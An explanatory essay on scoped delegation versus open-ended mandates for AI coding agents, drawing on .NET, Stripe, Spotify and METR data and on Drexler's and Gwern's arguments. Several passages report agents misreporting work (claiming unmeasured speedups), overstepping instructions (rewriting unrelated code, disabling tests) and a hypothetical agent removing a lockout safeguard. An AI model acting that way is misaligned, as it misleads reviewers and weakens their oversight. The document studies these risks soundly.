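# Small tasks or broad mandates: what software engineering shows about delegating work to AI

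## From code completion to agents that open pull requests

AI coding tools use large language models to write, change and test software. When they came into wide use in 2022, they suggested the next few lines while a developer typed. By late 2026 the leading products take a written goal, split it into tasks, work on the vendor's computers while the developer is elsewhere, and send back finished changes for approval. No other line of work has handed over as much to AI, so software is the best place to study how much a person should decide before delegating work, a question other trades will face later.

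In *scoped delegation*, a person gives the AI a bounded task and fixes its goal, its limits and the test of completion beforehand. In an *open-ended mandate*, the AI receives a broad goal and chooses the tasks, their order and when to stop. Some people who build or study these tools expect most of the benefit to come from small, well-specified tasks, and others expect far more from mandates. A third view is that the choice matters less than either side thinks, because people still have to review and release whatever the AI produces.

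### How a change reaches users

Suppose a support worker at an online shop notices that the password-reset form rejects any email address with a plus sign in it, so some customers cannot get back into their accounts. The worker writes a *ticket*, a request for one piece of work that the team keeps in its issue tracker. GitHub, a site where many developers store code and coordinate, calls a ticket an "issue". The team discusses the ticket until they agree on what needs doing, and a developer takes it on.

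The shop's code is kept in a *repository*, which holds the files and a record of every change made to them. The developer opens a *branch*, a separate line of work that doesn't affect anyone else's, and corrects the faulty rule. She also adds a *test*, a small program that submits an address with a plus sign and raises an error if the form rejects it. Then she records her edits as a *commit*, a bundle of related changes with a short description. If the correction breaks something, the team can reverse that commit and leave the rest of the code alone.

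Once the branch is ready, she submits a *pull request*, a proposal to add her changes to the main codebase. Colleagues review it and ask for alterations, and many teams also automatically run all the project's tests on every proposal, a practice called continuous integration (CI). If the reviewers are satisfied, someone *merges* the pull request into the main branch. Research on AI agents often uses the *merge rate*, the share of decided pull requests that reviewers accepted.

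Merged code has not yet reached customers. From time to time the team packages the code as a *release*, a version with its own number and a list of what changed. For a website, someone must also *deploy* the code, meaning install it on the live servers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, treats this path as a hierarchy in which lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases. The hierarchy is useful for placing the tools, because each generation has taken over work further along it.

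### Autocomplete, chat and agents

GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. It was the first widely adopted tool of the kind now called *autocomplete*. As a developer types code or a comment in plain English, the model uses the surrounding text to suggest what comes next, and the developer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. Codeium followed in late 2022, Cursor in March 2023 and Amazon's CodeWhisperer in April 2023. Autocomplete helps developers write lines faster but doesn't change any later stage of the work. Demirer and colleagues cite field experiments that found a gain of roughly 26%.

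Chat came next. After November 2022, developers began pasting error messages and puzzling code into ChatGPT and copying the answers back by hand. In September 2023, Copilot and Cursor put a chat window inside the editor, which gave the model direct access to the project, so developers no longer had to copy text back and forth. Demirer and colleagues left chat out of their comparison of generations because people use chatbots on so many platforms and for so much besides code.

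In early 2025 the tools became *agents*. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other programs. It opens a file or runs a test, receives the result, and uses that result to choose its next step. An *interactive agent*, which some papers call a "sync agent", does this while the developer watches. It can search the whole codebase, edit several files, run the tests and try again when they fail. The developer approves or rejects the changes and remains responsible for putting them into the codebase. Some of these agents run inside the editor, as in Cursor and Copilot, while others, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, run from the command line.

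*Background agents* ("async agents" in some papers) arrived within one week of May 2025. On 16 May OpenAI released a research preview of Codex, which ran each task in its own sealed cloud environment containing a copy of the repository. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task took between 1 and 30 minutes, and the user could watch the agent but not correct it midway. At launch the agent had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI advised users to give "well-scoped tasks" to several agents at once, which makes it worth measuring *concurrency*, the number of agents one person has running at the same time. OpenAI also called manual review of all agent-written code essential.

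Three days later GitHub (2025) opened a preview of its Copilot coding agent, which fits the older workflow more closely. The developer assigns a ticket to Copilot as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine, copies the repository onto it, searches for the relevant code, and pushes commits to a draft pull request as it works. When it finishes, it tags her for review, and it revises the code if she leaves comments. GitHub recommended it for low-to-medium complexity tasks in codebases that already had good tests. Both companies introduced their background agents as tools for delegating well-defined tasks.

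In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) list four ways such agents differ from the earlier assistants: they finish tasks without continuous guidance, work across entire codebases, break requirements into steps, and contribute mainly through pull requests. The distinction between interactive and background agents is much less clear. Codex and Claude Code can each work either way, and Demirer and colleagues concede that the practical difference lies in the complexity of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

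### The long-running systems of 2026

By the middle of 2026, even an ordinary session consisted mostly of the agent working alone. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues examined a sample of Copilot activity from June 2026 covering 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions. Users sent few messages, and each one started a long loop in which nearly every model call was paired with one tool call. The sample contained 761 million model calls, almost 60 per session. Between loops, the agent typically sat idle for minutes until the user sent another message.

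The newer products remove some of that waiting by having an AI hand out the tasks. In *Introducing Projects*, Robbins and Lindh describe Cursor's Projects feature, in which a coordinator agent directs other agents, potentially thousands of them, over months, and writes no code itself. The coordinator can start work without being asked, by running on a schedule or following a chat channel where people report bugs. Cursor's engineers use Projects for large features, for migrations (moving hundreds of files from one framework to another) and for upkeep that has no natural end. One engineer runs a Project that keeps the company's interface components consistent. It scans every new pull request and, when it finds the same mistake twice, adds an automatic rule against it.

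Anthropic added its own Projects to Claude Code in September 2026. The German news site ifun reported in *Claude Code* that the user describes the result she wants in one central conversation, and Claude divides up the work and starts parallel sessions as needed. In its current documentation, which includes the Japanese-language page *Claude がプロジェクトで進行中の作業を調整する*, Anthropic recommends a Project when the goal outlasts a single session and keeps producing new tasks. For a job such as fixing one unreliable login test, it tells users to start a single session themselves. The coordinating Claude receives the sessions' reports but does not see every step they take.

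Developers can also build agents with no end date. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that these "always-on" agents are idle most of the time. An event or a timer starts the agent, which completes some work, saves what the next run will need, and stops. Anthropic attributes the recent interest in them partly to better judgment in the newest models and partly to lower prices. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, while the saving on typical workloads was 40%.

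OpenAI took a slightly different approach with /goal, a Codex command that keeps one agent working until it has met a stated aim. JDN's *Agents de code*, a French report from an OpenAI developer event in Paris in late October, gives the example of moving the payment module to the new interface and stopping when all tests pass and no call to the old interface remains. The program around the model stores the goal separately, so it isn't lost when the agent condenses its working notes. But the model itself judges whether it has met the goal. For daily work, OpenAI's engineers recommended a single agent with a clear task and a way to check the result. They recommended teams of agents only for the hardest problems.

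On 2 December 2026 OpenAI gave the cloud version of Codex a browser and a desktop, so it can open an application, reproduce a bug by clicking through the screens, and test its own repair. Work seems to be moving toward this version, which runs unattended. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports OpenAI figures showing that the model now processes 3.7 times as much text per day in an active cloud conversation as in one on a user's own machine, up from 0.8 times in September. Longer jobs could explain the change, but so could more wasteful ones.

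### Scope, autonomy and authority

People often describe all this as a single progression toward "more autonomous" AI. That runs together three things which a developer can set separately.

*Scope* is how much a person decides beforehand. *Autonomy* is how long the agent runs without a person. *Authority* is what the agent may do to the world outside its own workspace: whether it may merge code, deploy it, or touch live data. The shop's trouble with lost accounts shows the difference. Written as a ticket, the need might read:

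> The password-reset form rejects email addresses that contain a plus sign. Make it accept them. Change only the reset form, leave sign-up alone, and add a test. The work is done when the new test and all existing tests pass.

Written as a mandate, it might read:

> Too many customers lose access to their accounts. Find out why, fix what you can, and keep at it.

An agent given the ticket still chooses how to write the code, but a person has chosen the problem and decided what counts as done. An agent given the mandate must find out that plus signs are one of several causes (the reset emails may arrive late, or the links may expire too soon), rank the causes, and judge how many lost accounts are too many.

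Neither text determines how long the agent works alone or what it is allowed to do. The developer can assign the ticket to a background agent in the evening and find a pull request in the morning. She can also give the mandate to an interactive agent, discuss each suspected cause with it, and approve every edit. An agent that may deploy its own work could take down the shop's login page while carrying out the ticket, whereas an agent that can only read the code could do no more with the mandate than write a report.

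Task size can also obscure the difference between scoped delegation and a mandate. The payment migration in OpenAI's example might touch hundreds of files and run all night, but it is still scoped delegation because a person has stated what counts as done. The same is true of a request to build what a detailed specification describes. When a coordinator agent hands narrow tasks to other agents, each task looks like a ticket, but no person wrote it. If the person supplied only a broad goal, the arrangement as a whole is a mandate.

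Vendors control an agent's authority separately from the task it is given. By default, the Copilot agent of 2025 could push code only to branches it had created and reach only a short list of internet addresses. The developer who requested a pull request could not approve it. Claude Code's "permission modes" determine which actions need a person's consent. In manual mode, the program prompts the user before most edits and commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model reviews actions in the person's place. According to Anthropic, a team that wants to use auto mode but have a person check code before it leaves the workspace can add a rule that forces a prompt before every push or pull request.

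Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many users click through by reflex. Anthropic published the figure while arguing for fewer prompts, and it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. Still, a person who approves nearly every prompt is a weaker check than the word "approval" suggests.

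The three settings affect one another. A broad goal usually needs a long run, and an agent told to reduce lost accounts can do little if it cannot see support messages or try out a fix. Authority has widened along with the other two. Codex began in 2025 with no internet access during a task; IT之家's *OpenAI Codex 云端升级，可借助浏览器与桌面环境开发并测试应用* reported in December 2026 that developers can now issue it temporary credentials and let it reach private databases. People also supervise agents less closely as they get used to them. The Cursor engineer who looks after the interface components reviewed every fix at first and now checks in where something needs attention, so the agent has gained autonomy while its goal has stayed the same.

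Published research does not always use these words the same way. Agarwal and colleagues use "scope" to mean how much of the codebase an agent touches. Demirer and colleagues write that background agents receive a "high-level task", but one of their examples is fixing a bug, which is very scoped work in the terms used here.

### Why the difference matters for AI safety

Much of AI safety research concerns systems that pursue something other than what people wanted from them, and the more an AI decides for itself, the more room there is for that. If an agent misreads the password ticket, the result is a bad change to one form, and a reviewer can spot the mistake by checking the change against the ticket. With the mandate, the reviewer has much less to compare the work with. The agent could also meet the mandate in a harmful way. If the shop locks accounts after several wrong passwords to keep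 thieves out, the quickest way to reduce the number of locked accounts is to remove that protection. Anyone who had thought of this would have ruled it out, but mandates appeal to people because they don't have to think of everything in advance.

It matters how much companies lose by giving AI only narrow tasks. If narrow tasks are nearly as useful as broad mandates, companies can keep to them and lose little, and a rule requiring this has some chance of surviving competition. But every firm that holds back will lose a lot if mandates are worth several times as much. Safety researchers call the loss from choosing the safer option an "alignment tax", and the difference in value between narrow tasks and mandates is one part of that tax that someone might be able to measure.

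A narrow scope gives only partial protection, though. An agent with a small task and the password to the customer database can do more harm than one with a broad goal and an isolated copy of the code. Anyone estimating what is lost through caution therefore has to specify which of the three settings they are restricting.

### Software as a test case

Software suits this kind of measurement unusually well. Tests give a quick and fairly objective sign of whether a change works. Version history records who changed what and when, and the stages from commit to release produce things researchers can count. Developers have also used several generations of tools in the same workflow within about four years, so Demirer and colleagues could compare them with one method.

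The record often shows which work came from an AI agent. Agarwal and colleagues identified agent-written pull requests by branch names that begin with a tool's name, by author names, and by the credit lines that Claude Code adds. They found misclassified and missing entries in the dataset they started from, and they would have counted an agent's pull request as human if nothing marked it as the agent's.

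The same features make software a poor stand-in for other work. Language models handled code well early on because code is highly structured and the training data is plentiful. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields. Even within software, their data leave out what companies build for internal use, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Mistakes are also easier to undo than in most jobs, at least until release, because a team can reverse a commit, while a surgeon or a negotiator can reverse very little.

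It is unclear whether this favors tickets or mandates. Developers were writing tickets long before AI, so precise instructions take them little extra effort, and a trade without that habit would probably need more effort to delegate scoped tasks. On the other hand, good tests let an agent catch its own errors during a long unsupervised run. In a field without such tests, an agent with a mandate would go wrong for longer before anyone noticed.

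## The case for small, well-specified tasks

People who favor scoped delegation want a person to decide what needs doing, write it down, usually as a ticket, and check the finished change before it goes into the main codebase. The agent does everything in between, which can include nearly all the typing and much of the debugging.

The reasons for giving agents small, well-specified tasks are mostly practical. An agent with a clear target and a test to run can correct itself as it goes. A reviewer can check the change against the ticket without also judging whether the agent picked the right problem.

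### Drexler's argument for bounded services

The view is older than coding agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that nobody needs a single agent that pursues some overall goal in the world and keeps improving itself. Many researchers who worried about very advanced AI pictured it that way at the time. Drexler reasoned that people value AI for services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and that each service is a bounded task that doesn't require every ability. He added that developing new services is itself a service AI can provide. He concluded that a large collection of task-focused systems could do whatever a general agent could, so that such agents "offer no compelling value".

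Drexler drew partly on ordinary software engineering. Programmers divide a large system into modules with defined functions, so that they can test, repair or replace one without disturbing the rest. If AI systems have the same structure, people can test the parts separately and have one system criticize another's proposals. Bounded tasks also ease the classic worry that AI systems will seek money and power. An agent with a lasting goal has reason to gather both, since they help with almost any goal, but a system whose job ends this afternoon gains nothing from them.

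Drexler accepted that competition would force people to hand over the decisions as well in missile guidance and high-speed trading, where people are too slow. For larger choices, he thought people would have both the time and good reason to keep control, because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a person can choose one quickly.

That reasoning works best when there are few choices and each matters a lot. A busy software team makes many small ones, and it is less clear that a person can review a menu of options for each. Drexler's services can also coordinate other services, so a person who sets a bounded goal need not write every ticket under it. The argument therefore supports having people choose the goals more strongly than it supports having them control each ticket.

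The same general model now writes code, translates and plans, whereas Drexler expected different services to run on largely separate systems. Only the model's instructions, tools and permissions keep it to a narrow task, and a user can loosen them in a minute. Drexler conceded that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and expected someone to build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

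### Ten months of tickets at Microsoft

One of the most detailed public records of ticket-sized delegation comes from .NET, a platform millions of developers use to build software. Its core repository, dotnet/runtime, has about 14 million lines, and a mistake there can affect most of Microsoft's own services. The team began using GitHub's Copilot agent on its launch day in May 2025. *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026) counts the results up to 22 March 2026. Toub works on .NET at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, but the repository is public and anyone can repeat the count.

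The agent opened 878 pull requests, each at a maintainer's request. Reviewers merged 535, another 253 were closed without merging, and 90 were still open. Excluding the open ones, the merge rate was 67.9%, against 87.1% for Microsoft staff and 79.7% for outside contributors. This slightly understates the agent's performance, because 56 of the closed pull requests contained no changes, usually because someone had dropped the task before the agent started or the problem had already gone away. Without those, the rate is 73%.

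Small changes did best, though the decline with size is not steady:

| Lines changed | Merge rate | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80.0% | 128 of 160 |
| 11–50 | 76.9% | 150 of 195 |
| 51–100 | 75.0% | 78 of 104 |
| 101–500 | 64.0% | 126 of 197 |
| 501–1,000 | 68.2% | 30 of 44 |
| Over 1,000 | 71.9% | 23 of 32 |

Toub's explanation for the recovery is that the largest changes tend to be carefully scoped mechanical jobs, such as regenerating code, while changes of 101 to 500 lines often involve several interacting parts. The group of largest changes has only 32 cases, so two or three different outcomes would move its rate by six to nine percentage points. Toub's broader conclusion that scope matters more than size fits these figures but also has other support.

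The type of work made a bigger difference. The merge rate was 84.7% for removing and cleaning up old code, 75.6% for writing tests, 69.4% for bug fixes (the largest group, with 317 pull requests), 64.5% for new features, and 54.5% for performance work. The agent could write a complicated optimization when told exactly what to do, but it would also claim that a change doubled the speed without having measured anything. The team now requires benchmark results before merging any performance change.

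In the first weeks the agent could hardly do the job. A firewall blocked the packages that the build needs, and no file explained how to build the project, so the agent proposed code that it could not compile or test. People on Hacker News and Reddit mocked the results. The team then opened the firewall and wrote an instruction file. The merge rate was 38.1% before the first of these fixes and 69% afterwards. Toub credits preparation more than better models. Preparation plausibly helped, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The first fixes came in May 2025, and there were only 24 pull requests that month, so the "before" figure is based on 24 cases at most. Toub also acknowledges that the models later improved and people learned what to assign.

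On a Saturday in October 2025, Toub spent about an hour at a child's birthday party scrolling through old tickets on a phone, and assigned the agent more than 20 that looked clear and manageable. By evening Toub had reviewed 22 pull requests. One fixed a fault that appeared when several threads used the same data object. Toub had guessed the cause and included it in the request, and the review took ten minutes. In another, the agent had traced a subtle bug in unfamiliar code, which might have taken a person hours or a day. Its one-line fix took five minutes to check.

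Other tasks went less smoothly. For one ticket, the agent made the rules about certain search patterns stricter, but it had to alter existing tests to do so. On reading those alterations, Toub realized that the old behavior was deliberate and closed the ticket. The team abandoned another change, to a hashing routine on Windows, after more than 20 commits because the agent could not test its own work there. Toub rated the agent excellent at carrying out well-specified changes, very good at investigating, and relatively poor at designing solutions.

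In January 2026 Toub opened nine pull requests on a flight to Redmond, using only a phone. Seven eventually merged. One of them removed obsolete conditions from 112 files, although the agent searched only part of the repository until Toub told it to search the rest. Changes like these needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review each, so a few hours on a phone created five to nine hours of review for colleagues. Three of the nine were still open a week later.

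People also repaired much of the agent's work, adding commits to 280 of its 535 merged pull requests (52%). Among merged pull requests by human authors, only 10.3% had commits from somebody else. The agent's pull requests merged 86.2% of the time when a person had added commits and 55.1% when nobody had, but reviewers are most likely to repair changes they already want, so the gap is a poor measure of the help's value. Roughly 30% of the merged changes needed no further commits after a person had commented. The team later reverted three of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%), against 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), and Toub considers the counts too small to distinguish the two rates.

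Toub warns against comparing 67.9% and 87.1% directly. Maintainers gave the agent mostly bounded tasks, kept the complex and ambiguous work for themselves, and changed their minds about what suited it as they went. They mostly kept it away from the runtime's C++ code, for example. Because the tasks were selected this way, 67.9% is not the rate to expect on tickets drawn at random. This is less of a problem for the case for scoped delegation, because picking suitable tasks is part of the method. Not every closed pull request counts against the agent, either. Toub had an AI model sort the 253 closed pull requests by cause, and it attributed 112 to drafts that expired after 30 days without activity and 41 to a wrong approach.

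Toub also remarks that the agent "doesn't go beyond what it was asked to do". When a colleague reported that a decoding function mishandled spaces in its input if there was little room for the output, the agent correctly fixed only that case. The same colleague later found more variations of the problem and had to open a second pull request. This behavior is welcome to anyone who wants a ticket to limit the agent's work, but problems that the ticket's author doesn't think of stay unfixed.

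### Stripe and Spotify

The payments company Stripe built background agents called minions. According to Stripe's *Minions*, a run typically starts with a Slack message and ends with a pull request that has passed the automated tests, with no human involvement in between. When the test system detects an unreliable test, it files a ticket with a button that starts a minion to fix the test. InfoQ (2026) reported that by March 2026 minions were producing more than 1,300 pull requests a week, up from 1,000 in earlier trials. People review all the pull requests, which contain no human-written code.

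Stripe tightly limits what the agent can do. Each minion works on an isolated machine that cannot reach real customer data or live services. Ordinary programs handle predictable steps such as checking style and pushing code, and the model makes its own decisions only in steps like "Implement task". If the tests fail, the minion gets one more attempt, and then the work goes back to the engineer. Stripe's *Minions* describes this as "putting LLMs into contained boxes" and credits it with making the system more reliable. Stripe has not published how many runs fail or how large the merged changes are, so readers cannot calculate a merge rate to compare with Microsoft's.

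Spotify uses background agents mainly for migrations. It already had a system that ran scripts across thousands of software components, but scripts handle unusual cases poorly, and the one that updates Java dependencies had grown past 20,000 lines. Its agent, Honk, follows written instructions instead. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that these migrations took 60–90% less time than writing the code by hand, but does not explain how this was measured. By March 2026, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), teams were merging 1,000 of Honk's pull requests every ten days. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that a recent Java migration across the company's backend services took three days.

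Such a migration is still scoped delegation, however large it gets, and Spotify uses software to enforce the limits of each task. The third part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a second model that compares every change with the original instructions and vetoes about a quarter of sessions. Most often, the agent has gone outside those instructions, for example by rewriting unrelated code or disabling an unreliable test. After a veto, the agent corrects itself about half the time.

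This is hard to reconcile with Toub's agent, which never looks past its assignment. The two companies were running different products with different instructions, which may fully explain the difference. But one agent could also ignore a neighboring bug that nobody mentioned and still disable a test that blocks its work. If so, a clear ticket is not enough to keep an agent within its assignment, and its work also has to be checked.

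### When delegating a ticket pays

Whether all this saves time depends on a small sum. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a ticket takes 120 minutes by hand. To delegate it, a developer spends 10 minutes specifying it and 25 reviewing the result. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, and she redoes the failures by hand. Her expected cost is

10 + 25 + 0.3 × 120 = 71 minutes,

a saving of 49. The time the agent spends working is left out because she can do something else meanwhile. She pays the 35 minutes whatever happens and avoids 120 minutes of work whenever the agent succeeds, so delegation pays once the success rate times 120 exceeds 35, which is above about 29%.

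Delegating a task is generally worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than the time needed to specify the task and review the result, divided by the time the task takes by hand. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's study of AI on professional tasks, uses nearly the same calculation, but with the model's running time in place of the time to specify. *Management as AI superpower*, an essay by the management scholar Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, bases the decision on the same quantities, but combines the time for requesting, waiting and evaluating into one.

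By this measure, even the .NET team's weakest category, performance work at 54.5%, is well above the threshold. But the threshold differs by type of task, and a performance change that needs benchmarks takes longer to check. Some very small tickets also aren't worth delegating. If a fix takes 30 minutes by hand and delegating it still takes 35, delegation isn't worthwhile however good the agent is. The best candidates are jobs that are tedious to do but quick to describe and check, like the cleanup work at the top of Toub's list.

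Even a perfect agent would only reduce the time in the example to 35 minutes, a speedup of 3.4 times. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proves the general version of this limit and calculates from *GDPval*'s numbers that review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times. *GDPval*'s estimate, which included review and rework, was between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Once agents usually succeed, most of the remaining gain has to come from specifying and checking tasks faster.

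The simple sum overstates the time lost to failures. Stripe's engineers say that a run which isn't entirely correct is often an excellent starting point, and the .NET team's many repair commits suggest the same. If a failed attempt halves the remaining work, the expected time falls from 71 minutes to 53, and delegation would save time even if every run failed (35 + 60 = 95 minutes). A smaller reduction may matter less, since the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gave almost the same quality of work whether redoing a failed task took 80% of the full effort or all of it.

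Instead of taking over, the developer could ask the agent to try again. If she doesn't have to write new instructions and each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, she would expect to spend about 46 minutes. This is a best case, because real failures tend to repeat when the ticket is vague or the agent cannot run the tests.

But the sum is too optimistic about success, since it counts every accepted change as sound. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra defects per task that get past review, to find how much time an average defect must take up before the tool stops saving time overall. If delegation saves 49 minutes a ticket and lets through five extra defects per hundred tickets, it saves time as long as the average defect takes less than 980 minutes, or about 16 hours, to deal with. A wrong color on a button takes far less time than that, but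 a bug in a payment system might take far more.

Lijo's model also gives a reason to prefer changes that are easy to check. In the model, a reviewer weighs each minute of checking against the harm from a missed defect. If the agent improves, she checks less and about as many defects slip through as before, but if checking becomes easier, fewer slip through. The model also implies that a team needs a long record of good work before it can justify skipping review. If a missed defect loses the team ten hours and finding one takes five minutes on average, the team would need to check 352 changes in a row and find no defects before it could be 95% confident that checking was no longer worth the time.

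People who trust an agent too much will stop checking its work sooner. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not on people. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, a reviewer of business briefs checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

### The cost of writing the ticket

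The most common objection to scoped delegation is that writing the ticket is the hard part. Once someone knows that the form rejects plus signs, where in the code this happens, and that the sign-up page should stay as it is, little work is left, so delegating it saves little effort.

Suppose that in the example, 40 of the 120 minutes go on working out what the problem is, which the developer has to do either way. Delegating then takes 40 + 35 minutes, plus a 30% chance of redoing the other 80, which comes to 99 on average. She saves 21 minutes instead of 49, and the success rate she needs to break even rises from 29% to 44%. If working out the problem takes more than 85 of the 120 minutes, delegation cannot save time at all. So the objection holds for some tickets but not others, depending on how much of the work is figuring out the problem.

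Spotify's experience gives some support to small, well-specified tasks. The second part of its *Background Coding Agents* (2025) reports that writing instructions is hard and that most people have little practice. Some Spotify employees wrote requests so general that the agent had to guess the intent, while others tried to cover every case, and their instructions failed when something unexpected came up. The engineers advise describing an end state that a test can confirm and asking for one change at a time.

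The fourth part, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, describes a project to move about 1,800 data pipelines to new datasets. Writing the instructions took more time than any other part of the build. The engineers left out one of the three frameworks because teams' code varied so much that the instructions became unmanageable. Spotify says the project saved ten engineering weeks, but that is also its estimate for doing the whole migration by hand. Spotify apparently didn't subtract the work for the dropped framework or the weeks spent on instructions.

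In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) collected 3,180 pull requests by Copilot along with the tickets behind them, and had a language model score each ticket on 32 criteria. Reviewers merged pull requests more often when the tickets were short and well scoped, named the relevant files, and suggested how to make the change. They merged them less often when the tickets depended on outside services or special configuration. These are associations, and easy tasks naturally produce short, clear tickets. But if tickets do better when they suggest an approach, the people writing them must already have done part of the thinking, as the objection claims.

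Defenders of small tasks still have some good answers. Someone has often done the thinking already. Of the 464 agent pull requests in dotnet/runtime that link to a ticket, 20% addressed one more than two years old, on a problem the team had agreed to fix but never got to. Good instructions are also reusable. The .NET team's instruction file helps with every later ticket, and one migration prompt at Spotify serves hundreds of repositories, so the effort per change becomes small. Sometimes the agent does the thinking. In the one-line repair from the birthday party, the agent found the cause, which was the hard part.

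AI can also help write the ticket. Spotify's engineers can first talk to an interactive agent, which gathers information and drafts the instructions for the background agent. Toub planned one of the changes from the flight in a chat with Copilot before asking it to write any code. But if a developer approves such drafts without reading them, the AI is in effect choosing the tasks.

The break-even calculation compares two ways of handling an existing ticket, so it leaves out the value of tickets that nobody thinks to write. None of these answers addresses that omission.

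## The case for broad, open-ended mandates

Supporters of broad mandates start from those unwritten tickets. However good the agent becomes, a person still has to notice each problem, describe it and check the fix. In the earlier example, a perfect agent still left the developer 35 minutes of work on every ticket. At that rate she gets through about 13 tickets in an eight-hour day, and a hundred more agents would not raise that number much. If she also approves each step, she gets through fewer.

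A broad mandate lets a person get more work done with the same amount of attention. She describes the problem of lost accounts once, and the agent might then fix several causes. It might also read the support messages and find that many customers mistyped their address at sign-up, which nobody had reported as a fault. Cursor's interface Project already works this way on a small scale, since nobody writes a ticket for each rule it adds.

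Better models should also let people delegate broader work. The research institute Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The Decoder reports that the model scored 56% overall, the best result at the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

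Some of these programs may have been in the models' training data, though the models also rebuilt several that they showed no sign of having memorized. More importantly, MirrorCode tasks are large but not open-ended, because the model can run the original program, read its documentation and study example tests. Epoch AI says these together act as "a precise specification".

### Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools

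In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could work in "tool mode", where it would calculate the best action and show it to a person, but leave them to act. Google Maps, for example, proposes a route but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued that such tools would lose out to agents that act on their own conclusions.

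Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up a process with several steps. As one step gets faster, the others take up more of the total time, so speeding it up further helps less. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, improving the algorithm can never make the firm more than twice as fast. The gain from removing the overseer therefore grows as the algorithm improves. Eventually the firm benefits from removing her even if the autonomous system is worse in other respects.

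Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing well among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose only to report, and it can also run experiments or look for data it lacks. This assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, and Spotify's vetoes suggest that coding agents have not fully learned this.

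Drexler expected people to keep making the larger decisions. Gwern expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the handover to AI, but the competitive pressure for it to persist. Software offers some evidence of that pressure, since the leading coding products have all moved from suggesting code to running it.

But a coding agent that edits files and runs tests to finish a ticket is already an agent in Gwern's sense, so the argument is more about autonomy and authority than about scope. Amdahl's law does apply to scope, because AI hasn't sped up writing the ticket or reviewing the result. It also implies that removing only one of these steps achieves little. If the developer in the example never had to write a ticket again but still reviewed each change for 25 minutes, her best possible speedup would rise from 3.4 times to 4.8 times.

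### How much one person can run

If attention is the scarce input, people who run several agents at once should gain the most. Deng (2026), in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff ran in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it.

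To measure the time spent, Deng counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was steering several sessions in it. To estimate the time the work would have taken without AI, Deng had one model condense each transcript and a second estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the finished work. These estimates excluded failed or abandoned tasks and time spent setting up the agents. On 34 sessions that staff had also estimated, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's.

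The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x once Deng allowed for day-to-day variation. The table gives the central estimate for each person, with averages for the days they used Claude Code.

| Person | Agents running at once | Time savings | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6x | 11.3 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3x | 4.1 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1x | 3.9 |
| D | 1.17 | 3.9x | 2.0 |
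| E | 1.19 | 3.3x | 3.0 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2x | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1x | 1.3 |

Person A often had ten or more terminal sessions open and switched frequently between projects. He put his effort into detailed plans and instructions for verifying the work rather than handing out vague goals, and an agent sometimes then ran for one to three hours or longer. In the session with the highest savings, 196x, he sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 tools against a written specification. Because these long runs were on well-defined tasks, they are better evidence for running many agents at once than for giving agents broad mandates.

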